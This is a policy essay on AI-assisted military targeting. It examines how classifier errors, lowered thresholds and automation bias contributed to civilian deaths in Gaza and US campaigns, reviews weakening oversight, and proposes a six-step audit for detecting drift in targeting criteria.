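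A rough calculation shows why a stricter limit on civilian deaths might have saved more lives than a better classifier. According to the Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death*, Israel's own military data indicate that five in six of the Palestinians its forces had killed by May 2025 were civilians. If every death came from a strike on a listed man, and 90% of those men were militants, each strike would have to kill an average of 4.4 bystanders to produce that share. In that case, removing every wrong name from the list would have reduced total deaths by 10%, while halving the bystanders killed per strike would have reduced them by 41%. Many people died in other ways, so these percentages are not estimates for the real war.

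### What automation added

The evidence for automation bias in targeting is weaker than its reputation suggests, although critics of these systems often blame this tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough thought. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes an experiment he ran with two colleagues that found no automation bias. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system, especially if many civilians might die. Giving participants more detail removed the difference.

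That is a single study, and Shereshevsky himself urges caution. People in an experiment don't have dozens of targets to approve each day. Still, the result fits what happened in Gaza better than it may seem, because the army had told officers they could approve the machine's lists in 20 seconds. They did not need to be biased towards the machine to do so.

Units with access to the same database also followed different practices. Some officers told the Times that they would confirm a man as a militant only if they overheard him discussing his own part in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units it was enough for Lavender to list him. The military denies that this was its policy and says superiors would have overruled an analyst who relied on Lavender alone. If both accounts from officers are accurate, commanders or the officers themselves decided how much checking to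 do.

Elliott (2024) suggests in *Expedient or Reckless?* that the army built these tools to collate intelligence, and that officers used them to validate targets quickly once the war began. He also stresses that people set Lavender's parameters and, according to the sources, loosened them in the first weeks.

Besides adding speed, software made the wider criteria easier to act on. An order to attack every junior member of Hamas has little effect if nobody can find most of them. Shereshevsky gives the example of human analysts who identify 100 lawful targets in a year and a system that generates 50 in a day, about 180 times the rate. Armies have never had to attack every lawful target, and they usually haven't, partly because they lacked the capacity. Shereshevsky and his colleague Yuval Shany argue that software removes much of this restraint, so destruction can increase greatly even if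 every attack is legal.

Israeli and American officers wanted this extra capacity. According to +972 Magazine, the commander of Unit 8200 wrote in his book that a targeting machine would solve the "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. Just Security noted that Israel used to run out of targets in Gaza, but in this war it attacked roughly 25,000 in just over two months, more than four times as many as in its previous wars there. An American admiral said that 20 people using Maven and Palantir's software had outperformed the 2,000-person targeting cell for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The scholars Renic and Schwarz, quoted by Elliott, conclude that "target expansion, not refinement, is the point and outcome of such systems."

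A high volume of targets then weakens the checks on them. Elliott calculates that Israel attacked about 36 targets an hour in the first 100 hours of bombing, and guesses that ten military lawyers were on duty at a time. Each would have had about 17 minutes per target, which he considers too little for careful review. Cox, a former military lawyer, objected in the comments that not every target needs a lawyer's review, and that well-trained officers can make many of these decisions themselves. He is probably right about the legal requirement, but the intelligence officers were short of time too. Tracing the phones of a building's known residents could take over an hour, and officers often skipped such steps for low-ranking targets.

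Software can also change a criterion without anyone ordering the change. A classifier trained on civil defence workers will flag people who resemble them, whatever the official definition of a militant is. This is proxy drift caused by automation, although people chose the labels. Elsewhere in these cases, policy defined who could be attacked, and software determined how many of those people an army could reach.

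No one knows how many deaths each of these caused. Human Rights Watch could not document when and where Israel used its tools, and Shabibi had the same difficulty with Maven. Shereshevsky leaves open whether an army in such a bitter war would have destroyed much less without software. Netanyahu's reported demand to "bring down buildings", whether or not they were approved targets, is a reason to doubt that it would have.

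### Whether software is easier to audit

Supporters of automation could argue that a classifier at least makes the criterion explicit, because people can look up its threshold and engineers can rerun it on old cases. Nobody can look up or rerun a CIA analyst's sense of what a training camp looks like. SKYNET is some evidence for this view, since outsiders can calculate how many innocent people it would have flagged, while no comparable figure exists for the analysts who chose targets in Pakistan.

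Software could also catch human mistakes. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, by CNA, an American research organisation that advises the military, proposes programs that would alert a crew when someone new comes near the target, or when a building has changed since the estimate of civilian harm. The first kind of alert might have saved the children in Kabul if it had reached the strike cell in time.

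A record is useful only if someone keeps it and connects it to the strike. In February 2024 the United States attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and an American official said that Maven had helped to identify them. One of the strikes killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, and the military later accepted responsibility. When reporters asked whether AI had played a part, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that it had, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those the official had described (Airwars, *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?*, 2026). Even if the criterion was explicit in the software, the military couldn't establish whether anyone had used it.

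### A civilian classifier with a measured error

Proxy errors are easier to measure outside war. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues published a study in *Science* about an algorithm that large American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The health systems wanted to find the sickest patients, but the algorithm predicted each patient's future cost. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts that the algorithm's cost predictions were accurate for every group and that it did not use race.

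Cost was a poor proxy for illness because the health system had spent less on Black patients, who had worse access to care. At the same risk score, Black patients had 26.3% more active chronic conditions than white patients. Testing how well the algorithm predicted cost would not have revealed this disparity. If the algorithm had predicted a measure of illness instead, the Black share of patients selected for the programme would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

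The researchers could measure this error because the records contained both the proxy and a more direct measure of health. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) proposes a more systematic way to detect such errors, by testing whether an algorithm predicts what it is supposed to predict. It points out that an algorithm can pass fairness tests while predicting the wrong thing. A similar test of Lavender might check whether its score was any better at predicting who fights for Hamas than who works for its government. To run the test, the army would need people whose roles it had established independently, including confirmed civilians.

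Recent research on selective labels covers a harder case, closer to war, in which many of the true answers are missing. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* cites a 2023 study showing that evaluating a medical model only on patients with recorded outcomes can give a substantially wrong estimate of its performance on everyone else. Hospitals can reduce that problem by testing some patients whom the model classifies as healthy. An army could investigate a random sample of people with low scores, but it would have to assign scarce analysts to people it had no reason to suspect.

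Several lessons therefore apply to classifiers in general. High accuracy on a proxy is weak evidence of accuracy on the property that matters, test data can share the errors of training data, and a quota can lead a benefits office to lower its threshold, just as it can an army. Such errors can also last without secrecy. The health algorithm broke no regulator's rules, and hospitals kept using it until researchers compared its scores with patients' health.

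Other parts of the problem are specific to war or much worse there. Researchers could count the illnesses of the patients the health algorithm passed over because those patients remained in the hospitals' records. A man killed in a strike can't contest his score, his family may not know he had one, and the force that killed him may record him as an enemy because it never found out who he was.

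## Oversight that could detect the drift

Someone killed because of a wrong score cannot report the error, so others have to find it. To detect drift, overseers would have to notice a change in the features that count as evidence, the threshold, the labels or the check before an attack. Most existing safeguards can reveal only one or two of these changes. Several also examine one strike at a time, so they can miss a falling threshold, which shows up only across many strikes.

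### What a human approver can notice

Governments most often cite human approval of each target as the safeguard. An approver with time to read the file may notice that the evidence is weak. He is unlikely to notice a lower threshold, because the list doesn't show who would have fallen below last month's cut-off. He also can't tell from the file that the software learned from wrong labels. The time spent on each approval can also fall, and in Gaza it reportedly fell to 20 seconds.

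Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested how future officers respond to machine advice. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 university-educated civilians aged 25 or under. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then saw a recommendation attributed to an AI system or a human analyst, which was sometimes wrong, and could change their answer.

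When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets switched to the wrong answer about 8% of the time and civilians about 18%, after adjusting for age, knowledge of AI and other differences. Military training may explain the gap, but the experiment can't prove it, and the civilians took the test three years earlier. The figures come only from the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against a guide.

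Deference was much greater in other experiments. Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to tell enemy fighters from civilians in a simulation, then had a robot give them unreliable advice. According to UC Merced's *Study: People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI*, about 70% of their first choices were right, but only about 50% of their final ones, no better than chance. Participants had seen pictures of children and of the aftermath of a drone strike beforehand, and said they took the decisions seriously.

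Expertise helps only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in medicine, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones.

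The cadets probably did better partly because they could verify the answer. An officer deciding whether a stranger belongs to an armed group has no guide to compare the stranger with. He is more like the participants in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), who answered 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. They adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

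If reviewers treated the looser list in the earlier example the same way, they would approve 77% of the fighters and 61% of the other men. Precision, the share of listed men who were fighters, would rise only from 45% to 51%.

The same study found no comparable problem when people answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answer. An army could copy this by having an analyst answer narrower questions, such as who employs a man or when anyone last saw him armed, before seeing the man's score. Warnings may help too. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) reports three experiments in which people classified tissue samples, and finds that warning them the AI could make mistakes made them less likely to acquire its biases.

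Only teaching officers to distrust software would create other dangers. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian. In their experiment, people failed to switch to correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but that figure appears to include people whose first answer already agreed with the advice.

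An army can measure how well its officers review targets before approving them. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes exercises that test whether people recognise mistakes in AI advice. A targeting unit could add the files of known civilians to an officer's queue, with a block that prevents any attack on them. If officers approved 10% of these files in one month and 60% in the next, commanders would know that the officers' review had weakened.

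Drills would not reveal why people trust software more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn and colleagues point out that an organisation may instruct its people to do so, which is a different problem from individual bias. They doubt the reports that Israeli officers had only seconds to decide, and instead attribute the use of Lavender to the confidence levels that commanders accepted.

### A challenger in the strike cell

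After the Kabul strike of 2021, Lieutenant General Said recommended giving someone in the strike cell the job of challenging its conclusions. Armed forces call this red teaming. A challenger can ask whether a feature means what the team thinks it means, and can object when colleagues skip a check. But the challenger sees too few strikes to notice a falling threshold, and usually depends on the same labels as everyone else.

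The Pentagon adopted the idea in its 2022 Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. According to a May 2026 evaluation by the Pentagon's internal watchdog (DoD Inspector General, 2026), the Army reopened a school for red teams and held its first course from August to October 2023, and Joint Special Operations Command developed its own training on cognitive bias. The Army later stopped funding the school's instructors, although the Joint Staff, which supports the most senior US military officer, said it was exploring other training with the University at Albany.

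Some civilian protection staff also acted as a red team and pushed back on strikes, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), which carried ProPublica's reporting. The article gives no example of a strike they stopped, so their effect is hard to judge.

Volume is an obvious obstacle to oversight. US forces hit about 450 targets a day early in the war on Iran. Spending half an hour on each would fill 28 eight-hour shifts a day, but Central Command had one civilian protection specialist left.

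A challenger also needs evidence the team doesn't have. In the Kabul case, another person watching the same video might also have mistaken the driver for a bomber. The video didn't show the most useful fact, that the driver's office belonged to an American aid group. A challenger would need access to records of such places, a way to delay an attack, and a superior other than the commander he has to contradict.

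### What the Pentagon's casualty report leaves out

Casualty reports can reveal wrong labels by showing that people a force recorded as enemies were civilians. Congress has required the Pentagon to publish an annual report on civilian casualties since 2018. Few other militaries report publicly on the people they kill.

In the edition released in August 2026, which covers 2025, the Pentagon accepted that it had killed 153 civilians and injured 243 in three strikes in Yemen, during a campaign against the Houthis, the armed group that controls much of the country's north. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) reports that 80 died at the port of Ras Isa and 68 at a detention centre. Zahn and two co-authors noted that the Pentagon also acknowledged nine deaths and 14 injuries it had not previously admitted.

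This major admission shows that the process can work. Central Command relied on American intelligence, images and open sources, according to the Associated Press (2026).

But Airwars had referred all three incidents to the military. It counted at least 224 civilian deaths in at least 30 incidents during the campaign. By that count, the Pentagon accepted one incident in ten, but about two-thirds of the deaths. Smaller attacks on a house or a car are easier to miss than a strike that kills 80 people, and they may reveal more about how the military identifies people.

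The report also omits civilian harm from declared strikes in Nigeria and Syria. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) notes that the report leaves out every death from the boat strikes. If the government regards everyone on those boats as a narcoterrorist, a report on civilian casualties will never include their deaths, however weak the evidence about each man was.

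Even a complete count of the dead would not explain why they died. Central Command said it attacked Ras Isa to cut off the Houthis' fuel and revenue, and most of the dead worked at the port. Those workers could have been killed without anyone mistaking them for fighters, because the military had chosen an economic target. To help detect drift, the report would have to give the criterion for each strike and the evidence that the target met it.

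### The civilian protection offices after 2025

The 2022 plan would have made some of this easier. Its 133 actions included a central database of civilian harm, a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to study past mistakes, and specialists ProPublica describes as embedded in targeting teams. A permanent staff with a database could compare strikes over time and notice if the same proxy kept failing.

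By February 2025, the inspector general judged seven of the plan's 11 objectives mostly complete and four partly complete. None was fully complete by the end of September. Some of the trouble began under the Biden administration. Fourteen parts of the department struggled to hire qualified staff, and the steering committee didn't decide who was responsible for each action until December 2024. People who tested the database found it unusable.

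Hegseth then made much deeper cuts. Early in 2025 he asked the heads of the military's major commands whether to cut 65% of the staff, keep only a small office in Washington or abolish the programme. Nine chose the 65% cut and two rejected all three options, according to Defense One. Central Command warned in a memo that cuts would raise the risk of "target misidentification". The Army's civilian leadership supported abolishing the programme.

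By the start of the war on Iran, the civilian protection programme had shrunk from just under 200 people to about two dozen, some of them part-time. Central Command had asked to keep its 16 specialists and said it needed at least nine. The Center of Excellence's staff fell from 40 to nine during 2025, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). Officials said the remaining staff could not investigate major incidents such as the Minab school strike.

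The Army also stopped developing the database. In May 2026, Admiral Cooper of Central Command said he knew of one active civilian casualty investigation after the use of 13,629 munitions in Iran. He also said the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools (The Intercept, 2026). The inspector general had said the database could have supported such checks.

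It is uncertain whether more staff would have saved the children in Minab. Specialists might have compared the target list with a map of schools, but senior commanders reportedly bypassed warnings that the intelligence was old and could have ignored the specialists too. One defence official told The Intercept that Hegseth's subordinates would have sidelined even a fully staffed centre.

The centre has also built an AI assistant that summarises information about civilians in a combat area. In an Army exercise, it cut the time needed to produce an assessment by 97%, which would shorten a ten-hour job to 18 minutes. That could bring civilian protection into many more decisions. However, the 97% figure measures only speed, and a faster assessment could still leave out a school.

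In April 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, proposed rebuilding the programme with 70 full-time staff, about 35% of its former size. Nine commanders had preferred roughly this option a year earlier. In August, Defense One's sources still described the revival as a proposal.

### Inspectors, courts and Congress

An inspector general can in principle examine all four kinds of change, because the office can request documents from across the military. But Pentagon officials refused to let the inspectors observe a steering committee meeting or use the tool that tracked the plan's progress, so inspectors are unlikely to get a targeting system's training data.

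They did find that the Joint Staff had not set a standard level of confidence for positive identification, the judgment that a target is what officers think it is. The Joint Staff replied that the plan required only common terminology. Without a standard, two commands can both report "reasonable certainty" while accepting quite different chances of error.

The DoD Inspector General's separate February 2026 advisory on targeting terminology is classified, and the office offers no redacted version, so outsiders can't tell how serious the problem was or whether anyone fixed it. Just Security also reports concerns about the office's independence after the sudden dismissal of the previous inspector general and the choice of a successor with ties to the administration. In May 2026, the DoD Inspector General (2026) announced an evaluation of Southern Command's targeting cycle, which could test the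 criteria for the boat strikes.

Courts can correct one person's wrong label if he or his family can establish that the government targeted him. Zaidan and Kareem could not establish this, and the government kept much of the evidence secret. A court hearing one such case would also have difficulty noticing that the threshold had changed for thousands of others.

Congress has broader powers. It can demand documents, compare them over time and withhold money. Senator Kaine used his access to check the orders for the boat strikes against the Justice Department's opinion. He could not publish the military's three criteria, so voters had to take his word that the orders went further.

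Even a clear law may not be enough to secure oversight. Federal law requires the Pentagon to have a policy on civilian casualties and to operate the Center of Excellence. In May 2025 the department asked Congress to repeal the requirement for the center. Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* quotes Representative Adam Smith telling the Army's leader, "You are in violation of the law right now on civilian harm." Colby maintains that the department complies because the center still has full-time staff. The inspector general considered this insufficient and left the recommendation open.

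### Current rules on military AI

The main rules focus on the person at the end of the targeting process. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It mainly covers weapons that select and attack targets themselves, not software that proposes targets to an officer. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes.

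Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the American-led Political Declaration on military AI by October 2024. It urges governments to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and avoid automation bias. The UN's expert group on autonomous weapons has discussed similar language. Its provisional text of May 2025, as quoted by Kahn and colleagues, would have states "implement measures to detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". That text was a non-binding basis for negotiation.

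A force could follow this advice and still lower its threshold or train its software on wrong labels. In September 2026, witnesses also told a congressional hearing that approval might not be enough to ensure human control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

### An audit in six steps

A technical audit could cover all four kinds of change. It would work for human analysts as well as software, if the analysts recorded their decisions.

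1. **Write down the criteria and log every change.** Before using a system, the force would record who is a lawful target, which features count as evidence and why each one is relevant. Any later change would need a date, a reason and the name of the officer who approved it. Adding civil defence workers to the training examples for "operatives" would count as a change, even if the official definition stayed the same.

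2. **Record the threshold for every target.** The system would automatically save each person's score, the cut-off that day, the software version, the files the reviewer opened and the time spent on them. Auditors could then plot the lowest score accepted each day. If it fell whenever commanders demanded more targets, they would see a quota at work. Analysts who don't use scores could record their estimated probability instead.

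3. **Review a random sample without showing the scores.** Reviewers would receive a mixture of flagged and unflagged people, with no indication of which was which. They would look for evidence the classifier had not used, since otherwise they might repeat its mistakes. They would also need to be able to answer "unknown".

4. **Compare the results of strikes with outside records.** Auditors would choose strikes at random, including those that nobody had complained about, and compare the military's account with hospital records, families' testimony and the files of groups such as Airwars. People whose status remained uncertain would stay in a separate category and not become "enemies" by default. Outside records can be wrong too, so a mismatch would start an investigation, not settle it.

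5. **Give each label an expiry date.** The label on a building might last a year, while the link between a phone and its user might last only hours. An expired label would remove the target from the list until someone checked it again. Any override would require a named officer's written reason.

6. **Set a level of error that halts use.** The force would choose this before seeing the results. If the sample exceeded it, officers would have to stop using the list to select people until engineers had corrected the problem. They could still attack targets they had identified by other means.

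The third step takes the most resources. In the earlier example with the looser threshold, the classifier flagged 17,900 of a million men and missed 2,000 fighters among the other 982,100. A random sample of 3,000 unflagged men would contain about six of them. If auditors found six, they could estimate only that the classifier had missed between 700 and 4,300 fighters. They could improve the estimate by sampling more heavily just below the threshold, where missed fighters are most likely, and adjusting the calculation for the uneven sampling.

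Testing the flagged group is easier. Suppose a force will tolerate errors in 10% of the flagged names, and auditors review 200 names each month. A system exactly at the limit would produce 20 errors on average, but often slightly more by chance. If the rule halts use at 28 errors, that system has about a 4% chance of failing in a given month. A system that is wrong 20% of the time has about a 99% chance of failing. The looser list, which is wrong 55% of the time, would produce about 110 errors and fail in the first month.

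A 10% limit is only an example, and meeting it would not make an individual attack lawful. Auditors should also test the names nearest the threshold separately, since the average error rate for the whole list can be low even when the rate among those names is high.

### Who would need access

The auditors would need to see the training data, scores, logs, strike video and intelligence files. They would need security clearances and a legal right to this material, so that officials could not deny them access as they did the inspector general. They should not report to the command whose targets they review. According to Cohen's sources, fear of political consequences helped delay the standard review of the Minab strike, which suggests the auditors' jobs would need protection too.

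Cleared staff of the relevant congressional committees should receive the complete results, including every change to the criteria. Casualty recorders could submit names, places and dates without needing classified files, and the auditors could tell them whether each incident matched an American strike and how the military had classified the dead. Families would then have somewhere to send evidence. When Airwars tried to send its records of civilian casualties from the January 2026 attack on Venezuela to Southern Command, it learned that the command had no way to receive them.

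### Secrecy and speed

Armed forces have a good reason to keep the features secret. Taliban fighters stopped using mobile phones once they understood how American forces tracked them, and a published list of suspicious habits would help others avoid detection. But a force could publish its error rate, how often it changed its threshold and the share of strikes with an unresolved casualty claim without revealing any features. It could delay the figures by several months if current ones might help an enemy.

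An audited error rate is difficult to trust when outsiders can't inspect the cases behind it, and a government might appoint compliant auditors. Comparing the audit results with independent casualty records would partly test them. If auditors reported very few errors in a region where recorders had documented hundreds of civilian deaths, Congress would know to investigate that region.

Most of the audit would add little delay, because software can save scores and thresholds while officers work, and analysts can review the sample cases later. If a flagged case takes three hours to examine, reviewing 200 a month would occupy about four analysts. Reviewing 3,000 unflagged cases at an hour each would occupy another 20 for a month, so a force might do that only once or twice a year.

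Expired labels would delay some attacks. The delay is easiest to justify when the target is a building that has stood in the same place for years, and hardest when soldiers are under fire. A force could allow an exception for immediate threats and require auditors to review every use of it. If commanders began claiming the exception for planned attacks on fixed targets, auditors would see from the log that they had changed the check.
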